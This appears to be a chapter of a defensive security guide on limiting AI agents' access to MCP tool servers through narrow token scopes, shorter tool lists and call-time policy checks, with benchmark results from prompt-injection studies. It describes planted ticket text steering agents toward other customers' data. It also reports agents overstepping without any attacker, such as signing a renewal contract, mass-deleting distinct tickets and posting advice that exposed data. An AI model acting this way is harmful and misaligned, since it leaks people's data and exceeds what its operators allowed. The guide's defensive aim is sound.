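The 78.3% attack success rate with five connected servers was measured with an attacker already controlling one of them, a condition that retellings usually leave out. The figure therefore doesn't measure the risk of connecting an agent to five honest servers. The models tested are also two years old, and Maloyan and Namiot don't report how many of their 847 test cases each rate covers or how the three models differed in this test.

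The upward trend is more useful than the final number. Each additional server adds tools that an attacker can misuse through hostile text, so it makes sense that attacks would succeed more often. When the system prompt included a warning against passing data between servers without the user's confirmation, cross-server attacks still succeeded 47.2% of the time, down from 61.3%.

Some of the paper's other results are harder to reconcile. In one test, 31.7% of cross-server attacks still succeeded when the user had to approve data transfers between servers. Only 8.7% succeeded against a defense that Maloyan and Namiot designed, which relies on the same approval by default. Its other features might explain the difference, but Maloyan and Namiot report exactly the same 8.7% for blocking all such transfers.

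### How often 2026 models follow planted text

Newer models resist prompt injection much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, includes a general test by the security company Gray Swan. The Decoder reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Claude Mythos 5, 2.8% against Claude Fable 5, and 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. In June, Anthropic had described Mythos 5's result as the best yet on this test. Opus 5 also withstood every attack in 129 tests of agents that use a web browser.

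An attack's chance of success depends heavily on where the agent works and how many attempts the attacker gets. VentureBeat summarizes tests of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, with extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. A company can't assume that a good result in one setting applies to its own tool servers.

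Even a low success rate matters for an agent that makes many calls. If each hostile text works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* texts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts corresponds to a *p* of about 0.13%.

If 1 in 1,000 of the support desk's 800 daily calls returns hostile text, its agents read about 200 hostile texts in 250 working days. The formula gives a 24% chance that at least one of them succeeds during the year. This risk depends on how many hostile texts the agents read, so calls that return none don't add to it.

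The formula probably exaggerates the effect of repetition, because attempts aren't independent. For Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, it predicts 98% success after 20 attempts, yet the measured rate was still below 80% after 200. In some situations, the attack seems to fail however often the attacker tries. But real attackers can learn from their failures and choose easier targets. With a 2.0% chance of success per 15 attempts, an attacker who tried that many times against each of 1,000 companies would succeed against about 20.

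The harm from a successful attack depends on what the agent can access. A support desk may be able to tolerate a 2% risk of a misleading reply, but probably not the same risk of losing the whole customer list.

### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also misuse its access when nothing it reads is meant to deceive it. In a hypothetical example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may be within its payment limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee would probably check with someone first, and conventional software would stop because its rules didn't cover the case.

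The example company could have a similar problem with deletions. A worker asks the agent to clear up duplicate tickets, meaning three copies of one complaint. The agent finds 60 tickets with the title "Refund" and deletes all but one, though they came from different customers. The worker requested a deletion, and the token permitted it. There was no hostile text for a filter to catch. With a token that could only read tickets and post replies, the agent would have had to ask someone else to delete them, and that person might have noticed how many there were.

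According to the tutorial site HackerNoobTips, Meta confirmed in March 2026 that an internal agent had posted bad advice on an employee forum without a person's approval. The resulting chain of events exposed sensitive company and user data to unauthorized employees for about two hours, and Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A tutorial site is a weak source for these details. Still, permission to post on a forum can be riskier than it looks, because an agent can expose sensitive data it has no access to if an employee with access follows its advice.

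Meta's Rule of Two doesn't address cases like these, and Meta says the rule isn't sufficient protection against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. The rule allows an agent that reads only trusted internal text to both access sensitive systems and change data without supervision, so the agent could delete customer records.

OpenAI's guide suggests asking what is the most serious action an agent can complete before an independent person or system has to make a decision. The question applies to both mistakes and manipulation. For a support agent that can delete tickets without approval, the answer may be deleting every ticket its token covers. If deletions and replies both need approval, the answer is probably reading a customer record it didn't need. The company can restore deleted tickets if it has a backup that the agent's token can't delete, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's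 address.

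## Choosing fewer tools and narrower token scopes

A company can limit an agent's access by shortening its tool list or narrowing its token's scope. The tool list determines which tools the model can choose, while the scope determines which calls the server accepts from anyone who presents the token.

### What each limit stops

If the example company registers only the 4 tools its support agent needs, the agent can't call the export tool. But as with the Gmail connection described earlier, someone who steals a token that permits exporting can call the tool without going through the host.

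Suppose the company registers all 12 customer tools but issues a read-only token. The server will refuse any export request, but a thief or a misled agent can still read every customer record the worker is allowed to see. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), which proposes a stricter system for agents, notes that the server can't distinguish between actions the token permits.

| Problem | Shorter tool list | Narrower token scope |
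|---|---|---|
| A thief presents a stolen token | No effect | Limits what the thief can do |
| A ticket tells the agent to use a tool it doesn't need | The host can't make the call | The server refuses the call if it is outside the scope |
| An unneeded tool has a poisoned description | Keeps the description from the model | No effect |
| A ticket tells the agent to misuse a tool it needs | No effect | No effect if the scope permits the call |

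Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, found a mismatch between tools and permissions in six connections offered by ChatGPT and Claude. They compared the permissions that each connection requested with the smallest set its tools needed, counting the service operations that each set allowed:

| Connection | Operations allowed by the requested permissions | Operations allowed by the smallest sufficient set |
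|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT to Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT to Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT to Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude to Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude to Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT advertised its Gmail and Calendar connections as read-only, but their permissions also allowed changing and deleting emails and events. Claude's extra Drive permission was optional. A user who judged the risk by the tool list would have underestimated what a stolen token could do. The vendors may have changed these settings since 2025. (Zhu and colleagues label the Drive counts "Google Storage" but discuss them as Google Drive.)

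### Asking for more access when a task needs it

Model Context Protocol's security guidance recommends starting with a token for low-risk reading and requesting more access only when an operation needs it. When the client first connects without a token, the server's refusal names the scope to request. If the agent later calls a tool outside that scope, the server refuses again and names what is missing:

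```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="customers:export"
```

The client can then ask for a broader token, which the worker approves or refuses. Under the protocol, the client should retry the call no more than a few times.

This works only if the server checks every call. A simplified check looks like this:

```python
REQUIRED = {
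    "get_customer": "customers:read",
    "export_customers": "customers:export",
}

def call_tool(token, name, arguments):
    needed = REQUIRED[name]
    if needed not in token.scopes:
        raise InsufficientScope(needed)
    return TOOLS[name](token, arguments)
```

If a developer adds a tool but forgets to give it a scope, calls to it fail instead of running unchecked. The server still has to apply its other rules, such as the worker's regional limit. The Model Context Protocol guidance lists relying on the token's scopes alone as a common mistake.

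If a token starts with few permissions, someone who steals it early can do little with it. The server can also log each added permission, which shows investigators when an agent became able to export data. A request for more permissions may also expose an attack, since a worker who asked about a double charge has reason to be suspicious if the agent asks for permission to export the customer list.

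However, an agent's access tends to grow over time. Under the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules, a client that requests a new scope should also request the scopes it already had. Otherwise, an agent that alternated between two tools could lose one permission each time it gained the other. But the process has no step for giving up a scope when the task that needed it ends, so an agent that gets permission for one export may keep it long afterward. Zhu and colleagues' MiniScope system discards new permissions at the end of a session unless the user chose "Always allow."

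Unattended agents need more care because nobody is there to approve a request for more access. The protocol lets a client that acts on its own behalf either request more access or stop. If it makes the request, only the authorization server's rules can prevent it from getting a broader token. The example company should therefore set a maximum scope for each unattended agent in the authorization server.

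Developers also have to decide which scopes their tools need. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Scopes Working Group Meeting* (2026) acknowledged in February that developers had no guidance on defining and managing tool scopes. GitHub had to write its own software to request missing scopes, and some of its tools need different scopes depending on their arguments. A server may also have to decide which scopes a call needs before the tool starts, because it may be unable to refuse the call once it has begun streaming a response.

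*MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes how WunderGraph's API management software lets companies set the scopes each tool requires. Its examples are a low-risk tool that lists employees, a tool that changes an employee's recorded mood, and a tool that reveals the API's internal structure. The last two could both need more protection than the first, even though only one of them changes data.

### When the server names no scope

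The progressive approach depends on the server naming a scope in its first refusal. If it doesn't, clients should request every scope in the server's published list, `scopes_supported`. For example, if the customer-records server publishes scopes for reading, exporting and deleting, but its developer left `customers:read` out of the refusal, the agent asks for all three scopes instead of only read access.

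The maintainers' reason is that MCP clients are general-purpose and usually don't know enough about a service to choose among its scopes. When a client requests all of them, the authorization server and the user can decide which to grant at the consent stage. According to the Model Context Protocol guidance, this minimizes friction while following the principle of least privilege (giving a program only the access its task needs).

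The first part of this argument is reasonable. A general chat application can't determine whether an unfamiliar server's `records:basic` scope includes medical notes. If it requests too few scopes and the server doesn't report what is missing, the task fails.

But requesting every scope follows least privilege only if someone then removes the unnecessary ones. The authorization server may issue fewer scopes than the client requested, but it doesn't have to. A user may only be able to accept or refuse the whole request, and may not see a consent screen if the company has approved access for everyone. According to the same guidance, users abandon consent screens that list too many scopes. In its example of a dangerous stolen token, the token was too broad because the server published every scope and the client requested them all.

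The maintainers intend `scopes_supported` to contain only the scopes for basic functions, which would make the fallback fairly safe, but they list publishing every possible scope there as a common mistake. The fallback is therefore safest with servers whose developers chose scopes carefully. Those developers are also the most likely to name the required scope in the first refusal, in which case the client doesn't need the fallback.

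A client that doesn't know exactly which scopes it needs can still request fewer than all of them. When Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5 a planned set of operations and a list of which scopes allowed them, the scopes it chose permitted on average 3% to 12% more operations than the smallest sufficient set. A general-purpose client often won't have such a list, but a company that builds an agent for its own servers can make one. Model Context Protocol's C# development kit lets developers filter the proposed scopes before the client requests them.

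The fallback is a defensible way to connect to servers that provide too little information. For the example company's own servers, it is better for the server to name the minimum scope in its first refusal and for the authorization server to reject any scope above the agent's maximum.

### Counting ways to read and send data

The trifecta described in the previous section gives a rough way to measure the benefit of a shorter tool list. Suppose 15 of the example company's 40 tools read private data and 6 others can send data out. The agent could then read private data with one tool and disclose it with another through 15 × 6 = 90 different pairs of tools.

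Of the four tools the agent needs, three read data (tickets, customer records and known bugs) and one sends replies. That leaves 3 × 1 = 3 pairs, about 97% fewer.

The risk doesn't necessarily fall by 97%, because the pairs aren't equally dangerous. One of the three remaining pairs combines customer lookup and reply, which an attacker could use to get another customer's address. An address is usually more sensitive than a note about a harmless display bug, but both count the same.

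The count also doesn't reflect how much data each call returns. Suppose the company has 50,000 customer records. The export tool could return all of them in one call, while the lookup tool returns one at a time. If the server allows each worker 100 lookups an hour, copying every record through one worker's account would take 500 hours. Removing the export tool may therefore matter more than removing several read tools that return less data per call.

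Merging tools can lower the number of pairs without making the agent safer. If the servers replaced the 15 reading tools with one general tool that reads the same data, there would be 6 pairs instead of 90. In January 2026, GitHub combined its project management tools into three, which shortened its tool list by about 23,000 tokens (the small units of text a model processes). But one of the new tools can create, update and manage project items, so a company can't use tool names to allow one of those actions and block the others.

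A thief with a stolen token doesn't need a second tool to send data out, because the server returns it directly to the thief. The company should also separately review tools that delete or change data, because they can do serious damage without disclosing anything.

### Read-only modes and tool groups

GitHub's tool server lets a company limit which tools an agent can use. Glama's *Server Configuration Guide*, a copy of GitHub's instructions, lists a read-only mode, an option to exclude named tools, and groups of tools called toolsets. By default, the server offers five toolsets, which cover context, issues, pull requests, repositories and users. A company can also select individual tools, and GitHub's example selects two, one for reading files and one for reading issues.

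Read-only mode would have blocked the public pull request in Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration. It wouldn't have stopped the agent from reading the private repositories, so the agent could still have leaked their contents if another connected server had a tool for sending messages.

On GitHub's remote server, the client turns on read-only mode with a header or a special web address. Anyone who steals a token with write access can still make changes by leaving out the header and using the normal address. The company should therefore combine read-only mode with a token that can't write.

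GitHub's server automatically filters its tool list to match the token's scopes only for classic personal access tokens. With a fine-grained token, the server shows every tool and relies on GitHub's API to refuse forbidden calls. With OAuth, the remote server asks for missing scopes as they are needed. An agent with a narrow, fine-grained token can therefore have a long list of tools that it can't use. If the token is stolen, this is safer than having a broad token with a short tool list, but the model still receives the extra tool descriptions.

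### Limits to one repository or customer

A token can also limit which data the agent can reach. For example, a GitHub token can be restricted to a single repository. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for managing agents' permissions, argues that limiting an agent's access to resources is easier than constraining everything it might do.

The example company could do something similar by issuing a token for one customer when the agent starts work on a ticket:

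```json
{
  "sub": "worker-117",
  "client_id": "support-agent",
  "aud": "https://customers.internal.example/mcp",
  "scope": "customers:read",
  "customer_id": "C-2093"
}
```

The server would then refuse to return any other customer's record, even if the worker is allowed to see it. Unlike a broad read-only token, this restriction would stop the theft described at the start of the previous section, in which a ticket leads the agent to disclose another customer's details.

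The customer number must come from the verified account that submitted the ticket. If the model takes it from the ticket's text, an attacker can choose whose record the token covers. The authorization server also has to support the extra field, and the tool server has to check it. Some legitimate tasks would fail, such as a complaint about two accounts that the company merged by mistake.

### Separate identities for separate agents

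If the support agent and a reporting agent share one token, the token needs the scopes for both jobs. Separate identities let the company give each agent only the scopes it needs, see in the logs which agent made a call, and disable one without stopping the other. AWS advises companies to give each agent only the tools its tasks require.

An agent can also divide a task among subagents with different permissions. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a model trained to do this. In its case study, the main agent had to decide whether satellite images and other evidence justified a reported boundary change. It assigned the images, the survey measurements and the legal definition to three subagents. The trained model gave each subagent narrower access to tools and files than the untrained model did, and the task still succeeded. This is one selected example, so it doesn't show how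 often narrow access causes failures.

Even when each agent has its own identity, permissions spread across a company's agents can combine, a problem that *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines. For example, if the support agent copies a hostile ticket into a customer record, a reporting agent that reads the record and can send emails could complete the theft. The company should count read-and-send pairs across agents that exchange data, as well as within each agent.

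### Working out permissions from the task

Choosing scopes by hand is manageable for a support agent with four tools, but much harder for an assistant that handles hundreds of different requests. MiniScope is designed to automate the choice. The agent first submits a plan of its operations. MiniScope finds the scopes that would allow them, prompts the user to approve any new ones, and checks each call against the approved scopes. It keeps the real credentials away from the agent.

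To choose the scopes, MiniScope solves a small optimization problem:

minimize Σ *c*(*s*) · *x*(*s*)

Here *x*(*s*) is 1 if the system selects scope *s* and 0 if it doesn't, and *c*(*s*) is the number of operations that the scope permits. The selected scopes must cover every operation in the plan. Suppose a task requires looking up a customer and adding a note. A read scope permits 5 operations, a notes scope permits 2, and a full-access scope permits all 12. MiniScope would choose the first two, whose operation counts add up to 7.

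Zhu and colleagues tested this on ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, with user requests written by a language model. They compared MiniScope's answers with those of language models instructed to choose the smallest sufficient permissions. Three proprietary models found the optimal answer 70% to 83% of the time, and two open models did so 20% to 34% of the time. The language models did worse when a task involved several services or when several scopes permitted the same operation, as is the case for 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations.

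Scope names also misled the models. In Outlook, `Mail.ReadWrite` doesn't permit everything that `Mail.Read` does, although its name suggests it would. MiniScope avoids this mistake by comparing the operations each scope allows.

MiniScope's answer is always optimal in this comparison because its own cost formula defines the correct answer. It also finds the smallest permissions for the agent's plan, which may not match the user's request. If the agent reads an email with instructions to delete messages, it can add deletion to its plan, and MiniScope will find the smallest scope that allows it. The user then has to notice the permission request and refuse it. MiniScope doesn't claim to stop attacks that stay within permissions the user has already granted.

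### When there is no single smallest permission

MiniScope relies on counting operations to compare permissions. Xu (2026) shows why that can be misleading in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, which analyzes Microsoft's and Google's published tables of which permissions allow which operations. On Microsoft Graph, the company's interface for its cloud services, 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks had no single smallest set of permissions. For Google's services, the figure was 3.2% of tasks based on the company's groups of related operations.

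For example, two permissions let an agent read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service:

| Permission | Operations allowed | Operations that change data or settings | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 61 | 27 |

A company worried about disclosure might prefer the first permission, while one worried about damage might prefer the second. MiniScope's formula would select the first because it permits fewer operations. The table also shows that a permission with "read-only" in its name may still allow changes, although Xu used each operation's type and name to infer whether it changes something, and may have misclassified some.

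Permissions that allow the same task can differ greatly in scope. To edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel, an agent can use permissions that allow either 6 or 265 operations, and the larger set doesn't include all of the smaller one. Microsoft's privilege ratings often don't help identify the narrower option. For example, two permissions for managing access grants share the highest rating, but one reaches 11 endpoints (addresses for particular operations) and the other reaches 355.

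Xu also asked six frontier models to choose from lists that mixed minimal and unnecessarily broad permissions. They picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but the one that allowed the fewest operations in only 74.1%. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as narrow as the one they picked on all four of Xu's measures and narrower on at least one. In a separate test in which every option was minimal, telling the models how many operations each option allowed raised the rate at which they chose the narrowest from 54.6% to 79.9%. An approval screen could also show people how many operations each option allows.

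Xu's simulation of 23,448 tasks on Google's services supports MCP's progressive model. The simulated agent requested the narrowest suitable permission at each step, and in 98.8% to 99.5% of tasks it ended with the smallest permissions for the whole task. Gradual requests therefore seem to add little unnecessary access if the agent chooses well at each step. Xu generated the tasks from the permission tables instead of observing real agents, so companies may see different rates.

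### Matching scopes to the request

*Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the agent's request for access with the user's original words. A trusted program records the user's request before the agent sees it. When the agent asks for a tool, a language model at the authorization server judges whether the task needs that tool. This addresses MiniScope's reliance on the agent's own plan.

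El Helou and colleagues built a dataset called ASTRA from 12 public tool servers with 352 tools. They had GPT-4o write tasks that needed one, two or three tools, then paired the tasks with both suitable and unsuitable tools. Most unsuitable tools came from the same server as the right one, which made them harder to reject. GPT-4o also did the matching:

| Tools needed for the task | Accuracy | Share of necessary tools approved |
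|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 99% |
| 2 | 86% | 82% |
| 3 | 72% | 57% |

The system judges each tool separately, so the chance that it wrongly rejects at least one grows with the number of tools a task needs. If it approves each necessary tool with a probability of 57%, it approves all three tools in a three-tool task about 19% of the time and rejects at least one about 81% of the time. That is fairly close to the reported false negative rate of up to 78% for three-tool tasks. An agent that can't get one of its three tools may be unable to finish the task.

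It also wrongly approved about 7% of unsuitable tools for one-tool tasks and 13% for three-tool tasks, judging by the published accuracy figures. The researchers picked the unsuitable tools at random, so an attacker could probably find more convincing ones.

On a second dataset, Toucan, the matcher approved 86% of the necessary tools in three-tool tasks. El Helou and colleagues attribute the difference to wording, since Toucan's tasks often list each action. A support worker who writes "sort out this double charge" doesn't list the actions needed, so the matcher has much less information for choosing tools. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4o, but a vague request would still leave some doubt about what the user wanted to permit.

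*Beyond OAuth* argues that better scopes can't fully solve this problem. A scope can permit refunds, but it can't require the refund to equal a duplicate charge in a different system. The paper proposes PAuth, a system that works out the permitted operations and their details from the user's request. On the paper's benchmark, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of such systems, warns that requests can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may lead to broader permissions than the user intended.

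A company can combine these methods to rely less on any one of them. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan) proposes a maximum set of permissions for each role, a program that narrows that set for each task, and a list of forbidden combinations. If the program misjudged a support task, the agent still couldn't get permissions outside the support role. The list could forbid combining customer exports with outside email, even if the role permitted each separately.

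### The cost of narrower access

The most obvious drawback of restricting tools and scopes is that legitimate tasks fail. A client may also handle a missing scope badly. A user's report on the forum of the coding agent Cursor, *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, describes an error message that offered no way to grant the missing permission within the session. The user apparently had to log out and approve the connection again. Another developer, in *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, reports that OpenAI's instructions for requesting more access differed from the protocol's. These are individual reports, and the vendors may have fixed the problems. But if asking for more access doesn't work, developers have a strong incentive to request everything at the start.

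Narrower scopes also lead to more consent prompts. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that MiniScope prompted for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the user's habits. At those rates, a support desk handling 200 tickets a day would see 36 to 120 prompts. The example company could avoid most of them, because its support agent does the same kind of task each time and an administrator can approve the necessary scopes in advance. A general-purpose assistant has less predictable needs, so its users would probably see more prompts or grant broader permissions.

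Some services also don't offer scopes as narrow as the task. Permission to send Slack messages typically covers everyone in the workspace, even if the agent only needs to write to one channel. The company can set up its own tool server to refuse messages to other channels. But the server would still hold the broad Slack token, and an attacker who stole it could message anyone in the workspace.

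## Checking each call against a policy

A scope that permits customer lookups permits them whichever ticket the agent is answering. A check at call time can be more specific. It runs after the model has chosen a tool but before the call takes effect, so it can use the call's arguments, the worker's identity, the task and what the agent has already read.

*ActGov* (2026) describes one way to combine these. Its check starts with the smallest set of tools the task needs, then applies rules about the agent's earlier steps and the origin of each argument. A language model may label an argument's origin, but the decision follows fixed rules. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), tracks which messages, tool results and approvals influenced a proposed call. A rule against sending data out of the company can then depend on what the agent has read.

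### One call, from request to log entry

Suppose worker 117 asks the support agent to answer ticket T-4821, which customer C-2093 submitted. The ticket contains planted text, and the model responds by requesting the record of customer C-7710. The worker may see both records, so the token check passes. A simplified policy for this agent might look like this:

```python
def decide(call, task):
    args = call.arguments
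    if call.worker != task.assigned_to:
        return "deny"
    if call.tool == "search_bugs":
        return "allow"
    if call.tool == "get_customer":
        same = args["customer_id"] == task.customer_id
        return "allow" if same else "ask"
    if call.tool in {"read_ticket", "post_reply"}:
        if args["ticket_id"] != task.ticket_id:
            return "deny"
        if call.tool == "post_reply" and task.other_customers_read:
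            return "ask"
        return "allow"
    return "deny"
```

The task's customer number comes from the verified account that submitted the ticket, not from the model. The list `other_customers_read` comes from the agent's earlier calls. The last line blocks every tool that the policy doesn't list, including the export tool.

The lookup of C-7710 returns "ask". The worker sees that the ticket belongs to C-2093 and that the agent wants to open a different customer's record, and refuses. The log entry might look like this:

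```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-04T10:42:07Z",
  "request_id": "r-58213",
  "worker": "worker-117",
  "agent": "support-agent",
  "ticket": "T-4821",
  "tool": "get_customer",
  "arguments": { "customer_id": "C-7710" },
  "decision": "ask",
  "answer": "refused"
}
```

If the worker had approved the lookup by mistake, the policy would have required another approval before the agent could post its reply. Unlike a token limited to one customer, this policy lets a worker approve an exception when a complaint really involves two accounts.

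The policy doesn't check the text of the reply, so if a ticket led the agent to promise a refund the customer isn't owed, the reply would still pass every rule.

### Server, host or gateway

A company can put the check in three places, and each has different information available:

| Place | What the check can use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tool server | Arguments, the verified worker and the record itself | No view of the worker's request or of results from other servers |
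| Host | The worker's request, every tool result and every proposed call | Each host needs its own copy of the rules, and someone may be able to change its settings |
| Gateway | Every call that passes through it, to any server | No view of the worker's request unless the host sends it |

A check covers only the actions that pass through the point where it runs, as *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) confirmed with real products.

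The main reason to use a gateway is consistency. If each server did its own checks, the example company's three development teams would each write their own rules and choose their own log format. A gateway applies one set of rules, keeps one list of approved servers and writes one log, so an investigator can follow a customer's data from the records server to the ticketing server. Dhamsania considers checks in each server enough for a single internal tool, but recommends a gateway for more than a handful of servers.

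A gateway that holds the credentials for every service is an attractive target. If it instead inspected each call and passed on the client's own token, it would store no tokens, but an intruder in the gateway could still copy them as they passed through. An outage or a badly written rule there would also affect every agent.

The NSA mentions reverse proxies among several ways to add controls, but it describes security proxies that can interpret MCP traffic as limited and "still maturing". It advises caution with them, especially for sensitive data. Dhamsania overstates the NSA's position by writing that Microsoft and the NSA independently recommend moving identity, scope and logging to a layer in front of every server.

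The example company can check calls in more than one place. The customer-records server should enforce regional limits, because it has the record and can apply the rule even to a call that bypasses the gateway. The gateway is better suited to rules that involve several servers. For the policy above, the host would also have to send the ticket number in a form that the model can't alter.

*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes building these checks into the protocol, so that each call carries information about identity, delegated authority and risk. It illustrates the design with use cases and a mapping from threats to controls.

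### How Microsoft governs its own tool servers

In a published account of how it governs MCP internally, Microsoft recommends putting every remote tool server behind its API gateway, which authenticates callers, limits how often they can call, and logs requests. Teams choose servers from a vetted catalog. Before a server enters the catalog, its owner must declare what its tools do, what data they touch, and who is on call. Reviewers then test the server for prompt injection and check that destructive actions trigger a request for consent.

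When an agent connects, its client compares the tool descriptions with the approved versions. A setting called "Ask before edits" is on by default for writing, deleting and changing configurations. If something looks wrong, Microsoft can block destructive actions while still allowing reads, or use a kill switch at the client or the gateway.

Microsoft is still working toward logging every tool call and authorization decision from end to end, with an identifier that links the entries for each request. It also wants to detect unknown servers automatically and block direct calls to them until they pass an automated review. The account includes the claim that there are "no direct calls and no blind spots", which is hard to reconcile with an unfinished inventory and a gateway that is only recommended.

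Microsoft reports faster reviews, fewer unregistered servers and quicker resolution of incidents, without giving figures. Its account is useful for seeing what a large company considers practical, but it doesn't show how many attacks the controls prevented.

The inventory is difficult because companies get servers in several ways. Microsoft's separate guidance for customers lists three: Microsoft adds servers to its own catalog, outside vendors publish them, and a company's own developers build them. None of these requires a security review by default.

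### Policies written for each task

Researchers have tested call-time policies mostly on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases in simulated banking, Slack, travel booking and office work. The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. The benchmark also measures how many tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, which shows how much useful work a defense prevents.

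The best-studied system is Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025). A language model reads the user's request and writes rules about which tools and arguments the task needs. Ordinary software then checks every call against those rules and refuses calls that match none. The model can propose new rules as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether a proposal would permit any call that the old rules didn't. If it would, the change needs approval. Otherwise it takes effect immediately.

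*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL (2025), which splits the agent's work between two models. One plans the work from the user's request alone, and the other reads untrusted data but can't call tools. Planted text can therefore affect the data but not the plan. An interpreter records where each piece of data came from and checks every call, before it runs, against policies that developers wrote in advance.

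The published results differ a lot depending on who ran the test:

| System | Tested by | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Shi and colleagues | 39.9% before, 1.0% after | 79.4% before, 76.3% after |
| Progent | *SecureClaw* (2026) | 3.8% after | 60.8% after |
| Progent, banking only | Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS* | 46.5% before, 5.6% after | 79.2% before, 62.5% after |
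| CaMeL | Its developers | 0% after, with some models | 84% before, 77% after |
| CaMeL | *SecureClaw* | 0% after | 29.9% after |

Both systems stopped most or all attacks in every test, but how much they reduce task completion is much less certain. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls CaMeL's reduction comparatively modest, which fits the main result from CaMeL's developers but not the later run, in which CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks. *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the benchmark, which may explain part of the difference. The choice of model also matters. Yu and colleagues note that in CaMeL's original evaluation, task completion fell by 3 to 32 percentage points across six model configurations.

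Progent also depends on the model that writes its rules. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o, while Yu and colleagues used a much smaller open model for both the agent and the rules. On a second benchmark, ASB, Shi and colleagues reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools with names and descriptions closely resembling legitimate ones.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a later system that performed about as well as Progent. Neither system let an attack succeed in that comparison, and under attack the later system completed 58.8% of banking tasks, compared with 59.7% for Progent.

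A simpler defense from the previous section does surprisingly well on the same benchmark. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) cites AgentDojo's own test of a filter that uses a model to select the relevant tools before the agent starts. With the filter, attacks on a GPT-4o agent succeeded 6.5% of the time, and the agent completed 69.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 67.1% without the filter. The paper doesn't claim that its own call-by-call audit does better. A company should therefore shorten the tool list first, then rely on a call-time policy to deal with misuse of the remaining tools.

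### Policies written by the company

Rules derived from a request can be too loose when the request is vague. Twelve of the 16 attacks that got past Progent in Yu and colleagues' test involved two requests to pay a bill. Neither request named the recipient's account, so the rules couldn't specify it in advance, and an attacker's account number passed the policy check.

Yu and colleagues' own system, NOMOS, starts from a company's written policy instead. A language model turns the policy into rules once, and software applies them to every call. For the bank, one rule allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or who appeared in the transaction history. The attack success rate fell from 46.5% to zero in 288 tests. The completion rate for ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, but there were only 16 different tasks, so the true drop could be as small as nearly zero or as large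 as about 20 points.

The benchmark's count of zero successful attacks excludes 8 of the 288 tests, in which the planted text led the agent to send money to someone already in the transaction history. The policy allowed these payments, but the user hadn't asked for them. With a different model, this happened in 11 of 140 tests. Yu and colleagues also wrote the banking policy themselves, so a real bank's policy might be harder to translate into rules.

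Their other test is closer to the support desk. τ²-bench simulates customer service under written company rules, with no attacker. The researchers counted how many of the agent's changes, such as altering a booking, broke the rules:

| Simulated company | Changes that broke a rule, without NOMOS | With NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Retailer | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

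With the rules in place, the airline agent made about a third as many changes but completed 47.6% of tasks on a single attempt, up from 39.2%. The rules presumably blocked many changes it shouldn't have made. The retail agent's task completion didn't change significantly. These results are good evidence that call-time rules can catch an agent's own mistakes, which resistance to prompt injection doesn't address.

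Yu and colleagues report that FORGE also raised successful trials on τ²-bench from 52 to 88 out of 90, though on only six selected tasks. In FORGE, a language model translates the company's policy into formal rules, and people review them. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested its own checks on τ²-bench and found no significant effect, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the rules.

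Correct rules are hard to write. When Yu and colleagues had a model turn the airline's policy into rules, 36.7% of its proposals had structural faults. One rule required users to sign in "before any action", which also blocked the two tools needed to sign them in. Another required confirmation for eight tools that only read data, including one that checks a flight's status. Without automatic checks on the proposed rules, 8 of the 14 airline rules wouldn't have worked.

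Some bad rules look fine until someone tries them. Researchers replayed old conversations from a simulated phone company against its rules and found that one rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests made during successful conversations. The example company could replay a few weeks of logged calls in the same way before it starts blocking anything, and investigate every refusal of a call that a worker considers legitimate.

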